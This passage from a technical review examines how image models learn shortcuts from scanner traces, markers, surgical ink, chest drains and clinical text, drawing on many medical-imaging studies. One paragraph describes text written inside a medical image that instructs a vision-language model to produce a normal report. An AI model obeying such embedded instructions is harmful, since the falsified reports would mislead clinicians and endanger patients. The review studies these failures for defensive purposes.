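They then tried to remove the fingerprints. They adjusted for the laser's energy, realigned the early sensors, filtered out the interference, averaged eight frames at a time, filled in the broken sensors' signals from neighbouring ones, and shifted the images so that the skin was always at the same depth.

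To measure how well this worked, they used the normalized Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (nHSIC), which in its linear form is

nHSIC(X, Z) = ‖ZᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖ZᵀZ‖).

*X* has one row per image, containing the image's values along the main directions in which the images vary. *Z* is a column of labels, such as which device took each image. The columns of both are centred to average zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large if the images' values vary with the label. The measure is 0 if none of the values correlates with the label and 1 if the images vary only along a single direction that matches the label exactly.

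The corrections reduced the images' measured dependence on the device from 0.440 to 0.189, while their dependence on disease hardly changed (0.045 before and 0.043 after). The corrected images still depended over four times as strongly on the device as on disease.

Although the correction had more than halved the nHSIC, a network trained to identify the device from full corrected images reached an AUC of 1.0. On patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it scored 0.98 with all the wavelengths and 0.74 with only one. The nHSIC, a linear measure here, gives most weight to the largest differences between images, whereas a network can combine many small ones.

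This shows decodability, so Bender and colleagues next tested whether the device affected diagnosis. They trained classifiers to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, using data from 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients. Each training set contained 96 people. Half were ill and half had been imaged on each device, and the researchers varied only phi, the correlation between device and disease. At phi = −0.5, for example, one device had imaged 36 of the 48 patients and 12 of the 48 healthy people. (The sign shows only which device goes with the disease.)

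The test set had 64 people, 16 for each combination of device and health. The researchers used the results from these four groups to calculate how each classifier would perform at other correlations between device and health. The classifier trained at phi = −0.5 did well when the test correlation was equally strong or stronger, but its AUC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. A classifier trained with no correlation was stable throughout.

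The biased classifier's accuracy differed between the two devices by 50 percentage points for healthy people and 31 points for patients. For the classifier trained without the correlation, the differences were 7 and 13 points, which could be due to chance. These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people, but the bias grew consistently as the training correlation increased, and at a perfect correlation the classifier's predictions depended on the device alone.

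Bias already appeared at a correlation of 0.25, where one device had imaged 30 of the 48 patients and 18 of the 48 healthy people. A small study could easily have such an imbalance by accident. The task also made the shortcut more likely, because the disease was hard to detect (an AUC of about 0.77) and the device was trivial to identify. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on cues that are easy to extract.

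The study's main weakness is that devices 1 and 2 were different versions of the same model, so two identical machines might differ less. Even a single machine can leave different traces over time, because sensors age and manufacturers update software. A study that images its patients first and its healthy volunteers a year later could therefore leave a different trace in each group's images.

### The same tissue on different scanners

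Pathologists can compare scanners without differences between patients affecting the result by scanning the same glass slides on each one. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study that did this for pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on many slides and then adapted to particular tasks. In that study, changing the scanner left AUC largely stable but shifted calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates. A model can rank patients in the same order on both scanners but give them higher probabilities on one, so if a fixed cut-off determines who gets further tests, the choice of scanner could change which patients get them.

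Differences between medical centres are larger because they also include how the laboratory cuts and stains the tissue. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), De Jong and colleagues could predict the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy from the features of all but one of ten pathology models. The models' classification errors could be traced to misleading similarities between slides from the same centre. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) varied the correlation between centre and diagnosis and found that accuracy fell as the correlation increased, although it fell less with some ways of combining the parts of a slide than with others.

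### What an implausible target reveals

In most of these studies, researchers knew which trace to look for. Another approach is to train a network to predict something the image should not show. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a 2024 study by Hill, Koback and Schilling, who trained networks on knee X-rays from a large American arthritis project. The networks predicted whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans, with what Dartmouth Health calls surprising accuracy. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls the accuracy for beans moderate.

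Eating refried beans is very unlikely to change how a knee looks on an X-ray, so the networks must have used other information. The researchers point to confounding variables such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. If people at one site eat more refried beans than people at another, a network that recognises the site can predict who eats them better than chance.

The same cues could help a network predict a plausible target, such as knee pain, but researchers would then probably credit the network with finding a sign of pain in the bone. An absurd target works as a negative control because it shows roughly how well a network can do on these images without any direct evidence. A model for a plausible target should do clearly better than that before anyone concludes that it has found something medical.

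The control is imperfect because a knee X-ray can reflect a person's sex, age and weight, all of which may be associated with drinking beer. Some of the accuracy could therefore come from the patient's body rather than the equipment. The size of the effect also depends on the target, because beer drinking and knee pain may not be equally correlated with the clinical site.

The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to stop a network from using one cue, it learned another it had previously ignored, so their attempts to eliminate the bias were only marginally successful. This is a serious problem for any plan to remove traces from images one at a time.

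### What image encoders retain about the camera

Hospital images come from relatively few machines, but ordinary photographs come from thousands of camera models and pass through many websites that resize and compress them. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examines what 47 image encoders retain of this history. An encoder converts an image into a list of numbers called features. Many vision-language models receive images through an encoder like CLIP, which learned by matching images to their captions, so a trace in the encoder's features can reach the language model too.

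Ramos and colleagues first tested whether an encoder's features reveal how an image was processed. They compressed, sharpened or resized images in slightly different ways, then trained a simple classifier to recognise the treatment from those features. With encoders trained on captions, the classifier could exceed 80% accuracy in distinguishing six types of JPEG compression, where guessing would give 17%. These differences were often too subtle for people to see.

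Camera settings are harder to test because they correlate with the subject. Someone photographing a bird will probably use a long lens, so a classifier could guess the lens from the bird. The researchers therefore blacked out the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little for the encoders to recognise the subject. The classifier identified the camera's manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and over 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing. This signal is much weaker than the one for compression, but it comes from a thin strip of the picture.

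One study tested whether the type of camera affects how well encoders match images, using 730 objects and scenes, each photographed once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among photographs of other things. All the encoders did worse when these other photographs came from the same type of camera as the first one. One encoder that was otherwise almost always right fell below 85%, because it sometimes ranked a photograph of a different object, taken with the same type of camera, above the correct match. However, phones and older cameras can produce visibly different pictures, so this test doesn't isolate invisible traces as well as the compression tests do.

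Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive, and self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels or captions, were the least. Ramos and colleagues suspect this is because self-supervised training often alters the colour and sharpness of an image and rewards the encoder for producing the same features anyway. When they trained a CLIP-style model with such alterations, it retained less information about processing. But SigLIP, another caption-trained encoder, retains relatively little about JPEG compression even without these alterations, so they can't be the whole explanation. The ranking also doesn't hold in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, where the two vision-language pathology models were less dominated by the medical centre than all the vision-only models.

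### Tying compression to the answer

In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues propose a more basic cause: encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict the labels or captions in their training data. They test this with three measures.

*Metadata prediction* is how accurately a simple classifier can recover the camera or processing settings from the encoder's features, so it measures decodability. *Semantic prediction* is how accurately the features identify what is in the picture, based on the most similar images in a labelled collection. *Distraction* is how much the trace interferes with semantic prediction, so it measures reliance.

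To calculate distraction for JPEG compression, the researchers first give a test image the same compression as the labelled images of its own class, and give the other classes a different one. The trace then points to the right answer. Next they reverse this, so that the test image shares its compression with all the wrong classes. Distraction is the difference between the two accuracies:

distraction = |A(trace helps) − A(trace misleads)|.

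For cameras, it is the difference in success between the two versions of the matching task with phones and older cameras.

These conditions are deliberately extreme. When Ramos and colleagues assigned the compression at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images had the same compression. Stojnić and colleagues tested an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its normal accuracy is 78.2%, and they report a distraction of 2.7 percentage points for JPEG compression, 4.2 for resizing and 3.5 for camera type. The traces influence such a network far less than the content of the picture does.

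ImageNet's natural correlations are also weak. Stojnić and colleagues measured them with Cramér's V, which extends phi to variables with more than two categories and runs from 0 to 1. The value between JPEG settings and image classes was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to metadata, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two versions differ in many other ways.

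The researchers therefore created the correlation themselves. They combined 11 levels of JPEG quality with two ways of storing colour to get 22 compression labels, and assigned one label at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each training image received its class's label with probability *p* and a random label otherwise. At *p* = 0, compression is unrelated to the class. At *p* = 100%, it narrows the 1,000 classes to about 45, and the network needs the content of the image to choose among them. Cramér's V is roughly equal to *p*.

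As *p* increased, the networks encoded the compression more strongly and distraction rose. Semantic prediction on ordinary test images barely changed at low values of *p* but worsened at high ones. It improved on test images that followed the same compression rule as the training set. Zech and colleagues found the same pattern with hospitals, but here the photographs were the same at every value of *p*, so differences between patients or subjects can't explain it.

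The networks also became better at recognising resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture, although the researchers had tied only compression to the classes. A network that learns to use one faint trace apparently becomes more sensitive to such traces in general. (This also works in reverse, since training an encoder to ignore compression made it less sensitive to other traces.)

Differences between the networks' layers suggest how this happens. All the networks encoded the compression in their early layers. This information faded in the deeper layers of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but continued to grow in the one trained with a strong correlation. Similarly, Bender and colleagues found that the early layers of their disease classifiers encoded the device even when it was uncorrelated with disease. Finding a trace in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that it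 affects the answer.

For captions, the researchers used LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web. About 40 million of its images still had Exif tags, the data a camera writes into a photograph's file. A program sorted the captions into 6,238 topics, many of which were associated with particular camera settings. Football pictures, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers then made three sets of 6.4 million images each and trained CLIP-style encoders on them from scratch.

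| Training set | How the images were chosen | Cramér's V between topic and camera settings |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger link | For each combination of settings, only its 40 most common topics | 0.396 |
| Natural link | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker link | For each combination of settings, equal numbers from its topics | 0.166 |

The encoder trained on the stronger link had the highest distraction and the worst semantic prediction. The one trained on the weaker link had the best semantic prediction and usually the lowest distraction. Metadata prediction showed no such clear order, so testing only what could be decoded would have missed the effect. This experiment is less tightly controlled than the one with ImageNet, because the three sets contain different photographs. But its baseline is a correlation that already exists in web data, and at 0.255 it is several times stronger than the one for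 compression in ImageNet. (The two values describe different settings and categories, so they are only roughly comparable.)

### When the trace is the evidence

Camera traces are legitimate evidence when the task is to tell photographs from AI-generated images. Stojnić and colleagues used the features of their ImageNet networks to detect generated images. The ordinary network averaged 57.3% accuracy, not much better than guessing, while the networks trained with strong compression correlations did noticeably better. They conclude that sensitivity to traces partly explains why CLIP's features are good at this task.

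*Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) uses camera traces on purpose. It trains a network only on real photographs to predict Exif tags such as the camera model, exposure time and focal length. The method can then flag an image as generated if the network's features for that image are unlike those for photographs.

However, generated images also contain such traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network entirely on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality compression. This network encoded compression and resizing about as well as one trained on photographs. The generator had apparently learned to imitate the traces in its training data, along with their links to particular subjects. If generators get better at this, detectors that look for camera traces may become less reliable.

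A detector of generated images can also learn the wrong trace. Ramos and colleagues point to earlier work showing that differences in JPEG compression can distort the evaluation of these detectors. If the real photographs in a test collection are JPEGs and the generated images are not, a detector can get a high score by recognising compression. It will then miss a generated image saved as a JPEG.

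## Visible marks, medical devices and writing inside the image

Radiographers usually place a small lead letter, L or R, near the edge of a chest X-ray to show which side of the body is which. Hospitals use different styles of letter and put them in different places, so this *laterality marker* also shows where an image came from. Anyone can see this cue, unlike the traces of sensor noise or compression. Radiologists use the marker for orientation and then ignore it because they know it has nothing to do with disease, but a network trained only on images and diagnoses isn't given that information.

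### COVID-19 detectors trained on two sources

Early in the pandemic, researchers trying to detect COVID-19 on X-rays had few images of infected patients. Many took their positive images from one public collection and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested what models learn from such data. They call this setup near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the collections correlates almost perfectly with the disease. In the earlier two-hospital example, all the sick patients would come from site A and all the healthy ones from site B.

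They built two datasets:

| | Source of negative images | Source of positive images |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 X-rays from the NIH | GitHub-COVID: 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites |
| Dataset II | PadChest: 96,270 X-rays from a hospital in Valencia | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals in the same region |

The researchers built Dataset I to resemble the data used for the published detectors. They meant Dataset II to be a fairer case, since both of its collections came from the same region and research team. They trained a network on each dataset, using the same kind as several of the published detectors, then tested it on new images from that dataset and on images from the other one.

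With one training set, DeGrave and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.992 on the internal test and 0.76 on the external test. With the other, in which both classes were collected in the same region, the AUC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Since guessing gives 0.5, the models lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

The researchers also checked two other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had a similar gap, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The task might also have changed between datasets, since X-rays in publications probably show signs of COVID-19, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

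DeGrave thought that such models were rarely or never used clinically, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked. Several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

### What the models responded to

DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which are heatmaps like those of the horse photographs. Their method, Expected Gradients, gives pixel *i* of image *x* the score

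φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ].

Here *f* is the model's output, *x′* is a random COVID-negative image from the training data, and *α* is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends *x′* with the image being explained, measures how sensitive the output is to pixel *i* in the blend, and multiplies that by the difference between the two images at that pixel. *E* is the average over many choices of *x′* and *α*. A pixel gets a high score if changing it from its value in typical negative images to its value in this image raises the output.

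The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted laterality markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. They also highlighted arrows and other annotations, which appeared only in the GitHub-COVID images.

A saliency map shows where a cue is but not which features of that region matter. The researchers therefore trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Two more networks judged whether the results looked like real images from the target class. Converting an image and then converting it back also had to reproduce the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

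The generators made the lungs look cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of the disease. They also frequently added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. The changes together were therefore enough to reverse the diagnosis, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs.

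To isolate the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to roughly even odds. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of 98.8%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

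In another test, moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log-odds by about 6.5. These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker or the patient's position can have a large effect, but not how large that effect is on average.

### Why an external test can miss a shortcut

An external test exposes a shortcut cue only if the cue stops predicting the disease in the new data. If the cue still predicts the disease, it raises the external score, and the model appears to have learned signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues give the example of a difference in infection rates between men and women. If both datasets contain this difference, a model that recognises the patient's sex will do better than chance on both without detecting any sign of COVID-19.

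To see whether this was possible, they trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the projection (whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front). These networks also reached AUCs of at least 0.949 on the dataset they were not trained on. The difference in patient positioning between positive and negative images also appeared in both datasets. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their COVID-19 models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

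That conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external score came from shared cues. A model can recognise a cue in new data and still be misled by it if the correlation has reversed. In DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset II, 58.1% of the images in the positive collection were front-to-back projections, compared with 4.7% in the negative one. In Dataset I, the proportions were 26% in GitHub-COVID and 40% in the NIH collection. A model that learned to rely on projection in one dataset would therefore do worse on the other, so this cue probably lowered the external scores.

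If the external data had the same imbalance as Dataset II, ranking patients by projection alone would instead give an AUC of (1 + 0.581 − 0.047)/2 = 0.77, slightly higher than either external score in the study. An external test is therefore more informative if the researchers also report how the suspected cues are distributed in the test data.

Removing the markers would not have been enough. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) point out that contrast and sharpness also differ between sources and affect how the lung tissue itself looks. They compared detectors trained on two collections of similar size. In COVIDx, a public collection, positive and negative images differ in contrast and sharpness. In the other collection, from Henry Ford Health in the United States, positive and negative images came from the same hospitals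 and months.

| Training data | AUC on internal test | AUC on three external collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The model that scored worse internally did much better everywhere else. This supports DeGrave and Janizek's recommendation, in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that each institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative images.

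### Surgical ink on skin photographs

Before removing a suspicious mole, a doctor may outline it with a violet surgical marker. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether this ink affected a melanoma detector already approved as a medical device in Europe. The detector was a neural network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin). The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then made a third set of images by cropping the ink out.

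| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign moles correctly cleared | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The lesions were the same in all three sets, so differences between patients can't explain the result, although they could in the comparison of COVID-19 collections. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and more than tripled the false alarms. The AUC fell much less because it depends only on ranking. If ink raises the scores of moles and melanomas together, many melanomas still rank above the moles, but more moles cross the fixed cut-off for a warning.

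The model also did better on the cropped images than on the photographs without ink. Cropping removes other surroundings and makes the lesion larger in the frame, so this improvement may be unrelated to ink. The number of detected melanomas differed by only one patient.

The researchers suspect that ink was more common around the melanomas in the training images, which would make sense if doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises a similar concern about its own photographs, in which doctors might have outlined the thicker, more suspicious-looking melanomas. A ruler next to a lesion could be the same kind of cue if doctors mostly measure suspicious lesions. Like a blood test ordered at 4 am, the ink partly reflects a clinician's judgment, so a detector that uses it will give false alarms in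 a clinic that marks every lesion.

### Chest drains and the untreated patient

Ink may reflect a mistaken suspicion, but a chest drain (the chest tube in the earlier example) usually means that a doctor has already diagnosed the patient. A pneumothorax model that relies on the drain is therefore detecting treatment, and may miss the untreated patients an emergency department most needs it to find.

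In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found this problem by examining the errors of a model, a reproduction of a well-known network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the model had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain, and 80% did.

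| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Cases found when half of the negative images are cleared |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

A model could score well overall without looking at the lungs. Suppose it detects only drains, which appear in 80% of pneumothorax patients and an assumed 5% of everyone else. Its AUC would be (1 + 0.80 − 0.05)/2 = 0.875, about the same as the real model's overall score. For untreated pneumothoraces, its AUC would be (1 + 0 − 0.05)/2 = 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. The real model scored 0.77 on these cases, so it had learned more than how to detect drains, but its overall score alone would not have shown this.

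The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 also doesn't measure reliance on the drain exactly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle and radiologists often miss them, so some of the gap may arise because the cases without drains are harder. They also report that 90% of the model's positive predictions were correct in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. Some of that difference is expected because cases without drains were rarer, and a rarer condition produces more false alarms for each correct detection.

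*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence from differences in how well pneumothorax models work for men and women. Drains were not equally common in the two sexes. On CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays, performance differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). After the researchers balanced the two groups by the presence of drains, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They concluded that the drain shortcut caused much of the gap. A p-value above 0.1 doesn't prove that the gap disappeared, but the result suggests that an audit by sex alone would have misidentified the cause.

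Not every detector fails on untreated patients. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial network trained to recognise many findings, and split the results by the presence of a drain and other features. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* reports AUCs of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for the more dangerous tension type, and concludes that such a network can perform well in several clinically important subgroups. Training on more detailed labels may have helped, since a network that has to tell many findings apart benefits less from treating a drain as a collapsed lung. But the commercial network also differed from the earlier model in its training data, so the labels may not be the reason.

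### Drains, borders and markers in recent chest X-ray models

The drain shortcut has also appeared in newer models that learn from images and reports together. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six such models on the 25,596 test images of ChestX-ray14. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), all six performed better on X-rays with drains than on those without. This comparison has the same limitation as the original, because the cases without drains may also be harder to see.

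One of the models, MedCLIP, gave nearly random probabilities, which was puzzling because a model that relies on a shortcut should be overconfident. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* therefore attached 17 simple classifiers to different stages of MedCLIP's image encoder and trained them to detect disease. It reports poor calibration and shortcut learning at various layers. These results show what information classifiers can extract from the encoder, but they don't establish what MedCLIP relies on to answer.

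Measuring the effect is also difficult because public collections often don't record drains. The 2025 study had human drain labels only for the pneumothorax cases in ChestX-ray14, so it trained a network to label the other images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which uses drains as its test case, also relied on a drain detector to label CheXpert images. The detector had an AUC of 0.84 on a test set of only 60 images, and the researchers discarded the images on which it was uncertain. An error by the drain detector can therefore look like a change in the disease model's behaviour.

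ChestX-ray14 is still used to test vision-language models, although some of its images labeled positive were taken after treatment. For this reason, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its main test on SIIM-ACR, where a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax. The outlines confirm that the disease is visible in the image, but they don't exclude treated patients, and some SIIM-ACR images also contain drains.

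Recent work on borders and markers focuses more on training models to ignore them than on measuring how often they change a diagnosis. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term *framing sensitivity* for a prediction's tendency to change when the surroundings change but the medical evidence stays the same. They trained classifiers on a public collection of 21,165 X-rays, which included COVID-19, viral pneumonia, other lung infections and normal cases, while encouraging the classifiers' heatmaps to stay within the lungs. They report that this made the classifiers focus more on the lungs and made their predictions more robust.

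A heatmap that highlights areas outside the lungs is a reasonable warning sign. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) drew a region around the lungs and heart, with a small margin, and compared it with the areas radiologists had marked as diseased. Across three collections, the average share of the marked area inside this region ranged from 96.3% to 99.0%. Borders and corner markers therefore contain almost none of the evidence radiologists use for these findings.

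A heatmap confined to the lungs doesn't show that the model is using signs of disease, because Dack and Dai found that the heart and lung tissue alone can reveal an X-ray's source. A drain also lies partly inside the chest, so a model that relies on one can still produce a plausible heatmap. A more direct way to test whether a model is sensitive to framing is to cover or replace the border and see whether the diagnosis changes.

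Laterality markers can also act as a shortcut when a model has to say where something is on a chest X-ray. The model can tell the side from the marker or from the position in the picture, because the patient's left side conventionally appears on the right. *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) includes examples in which the model had to locate structures on mirrored X-rays with the markers removed. Neither shortcut works on these images, so the model has to tell left from right using the anatomy, such as the position of the heart.

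### When the model can read the writing

DeGrave's classifiers used the letters on an X-ray as shapes. They could have learned to use a smudge the same way if it had appeared in the same place in every positive image. Vision-language models can also read the letters as words. If "pneumothorax" is printed in the corner of an image, such a model may use it as the answer, as it can with a metadata field, even if it has never seen an X-ray with that caption. *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) found that readable text in a medical image can override the evidence in the rest of the image.

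The marker shortcut depended on a correlation between markers and disease in the training data, so counting the markers in each class could have exposed it. Text whose meaning reveals the answer can affect a model even if the training data contains no such correlation, and the first such text may appear only after the model is in use. Deleting the metadata or withholding the radiologist's report doesn't help if the same information is also *burned in*, meaning part of the image's pixels.

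Writing in an image can also work as an instruction. A vision-language model may follow a sentence in the image asking for a normal report as though the user had written it, because the model receives the user's request and the image together and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. A classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses processes the same sentence only as an unusual pattern. The problem resembles the false metadata fields in Chiu and colleagues' experiment, except that the misleading words are in the image, which is supposed to contain the evidence.

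A model that ignored all writing would make other errors. It needs the letter L or R to notice that someone has mirrored an X-ray, and an ultrasound image may include measurements that the user wants it to report. Even an arrow can be legitimate evidence when the question is what it points to, as is often the case in medical exams. But if the question is whether a scan contains a tumour, the arrow suggests that somebody has already found something, and a new patient's scan will not have one.

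## Clinical text that outweighs the image

A doctor who orders a scan usually writes a few lines about the patient's history, and a radiologist later writes a report on what the scan shows. A vision-language model may receive either text along with the image. Unlike traces left by the scanner, this text often contains evidence about the disease, so a model that uses it isn't necessarily making a mistake. The text is a shortcut when the model is meant to interpret the image but takes the answer from the text.

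### Why models favour the text

Developers usually build a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder to a language model that already understands phrases such as "suspected glaucoma". *UniMod* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinical notes often contain such phrases, whereas a photograph of the eye shows glaucoma only through subtle signs, such as the shape of the optic disc. A model trained on both can get most answers right from the notes.

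Once it does, the image encoder receives little training signal. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, derived this for networks that combine sound and video. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, suppose the text contributes *t* to the log-odds of disease and the image contributes *v*. The predicted probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(t + v)).

Each training step then changes a weight *w* in the image encoder in proportion to

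(y − p) × ∂v/∂w,

where *y* is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The first factor, the prediction error, is the same for the text and the image because it depends only on their combined prediction. At the start of training *p* is about 0.5, so the error for a sick patient is 0.5. If the text alone raises *p* to 0.95, the error falls to 0.05, and the image encoder's weights get a tenth of the original signal even if the encoder has learned nothing.

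Notes are sometimes wrong, so training still gives the model some signal to use the image. Suppose the notes point to the right answer for 95% of patients and the model predicts that answer with 95% confidence. The error is 0.05 for most patients and 0.95 for the few with misleading notes, an average of 0.095. Half of that average comes from the misleading notes, so these few patients matter most for teaching the model to use the image. If the model memorises their answers instead, almost no signal remains.

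Researchers had noticed the problem in smaller networks before vision-language models became common. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise actions in video clips. A network that used only the video frames was right 72.6% of the time. Adding sound reduced this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and a record of motion between frames reduced it to 70.0%. The larger networks could have matched the first one by ignoring the extra inputs, but they didn't learn to do so. The researchers attributed this to overfitting: the larger networks overfit more easily, and different inputs overfit at different rates, so no single training schedule suits them all.

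Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured how unevenly a network uses its inputs. Their network for recognising hand gestures had one branch for colour video and one for depth images, and the branches exchanged information. When they cut this exchange, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy, but the depth branch lost only 1%. They hypothesised that a network comes to rely on the input it can learn from fastest and then stops learning to use the other.

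Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that something similar happens in a simplified network with a one-layer encoder for each input, whose outputs are added together. For each class, one encoder starts with a slight advantage, which depends on the strength of its signal and on its random initial weights. That encoder learns faster, so its lead grows, while the other stays close to its starting point. The encoder with the stronger signal usually takes the lead, but favorable initial weights can give the lead to the weaker one. The network still reaches zero training error, so the neglect of an input can't be detected from its training results.

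These results apply only loosely to current vision-language models. Huang and colleagues trained both encoders from random weights, whereas the language side of a vision-language model starts with much more training than the image side, which probably makes the imbalance worse. In some datasets, the image also adds little to the text. Gu and colleagues trained a model to detect pleural effusion from chest X-rays and their reports, requiring it to predict the diagnosis from each input alone and from both together. Its AUC was 0.966 with both inputs and about 0.965 with the report alone.

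### More text, higher accuracy

In *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,090 medical cases and found that accuracy rose steadily with the amount of informative text. Their 2023 preprint of the same title, since updated, describes the design in more detail and covers 1,014 cases and older models. Of those cases, 945 came from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which each case has an image, a question and five possible answers. Some questions just ask for the diagnosis, while others include a detailed history.

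The models received the image, the text or both. GPT-4V Turbo, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, was right 37% of the time with the image alone, 48% with the text alone and 63% with both. Guessing would give 20%, and the people who took the quiz averaged 49%.

The model therefore used both inputs, but how much each contributed depended on the length of the question. With the shortest questions, the text contained no clues to the answer, and the model did no better with both inputs than with the image alone. With the longest, it did as well with the text alone as with both.

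The people who took the quiz did no better on longer questions. They may have given the text less attention, or the journal may provide more text when an image is harder to interpret, so that the added difficulty cancels out the help from the text. If so, the rise in the models' accuracy understates how much the text helps them.

To test misleading text, the researchers took the 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone. They added either a remark that a colleague suspected a wrong diagnosis or an invented patient history that pointed to one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27% with the colleague's remark and to 6.8% with the false history.

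The starting figure of 100% is somewhat misleading because the researchers selected only cases the model had answered correctly. If the model's answers were all either well-founded or random guesses, roughly two-fifths of the 348 correct answers were lucky guesses, which it would be reasonable to change. But on the same assumption, the model also abandoned at least half of its well-founded answers after the colleague's remark, and nearly nine-tenths after the false history.

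Newer models have the same weakness. In the published study, a misleading history reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 84% to 28%.

Both versions also include 69 clinicopathological conferences, long teaching cases in which an expert works towards a diagnosis. A physician graded the models' lists of possible diagnoses. Adding the images to the detailed text didn't improve GPT-4V's results and in some comparisons made them worse. The lack of improvement could mean that the text already contained most of the evidence, but the decline suggests that the images sometimes distracted the model.

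### Swapping reports between patients

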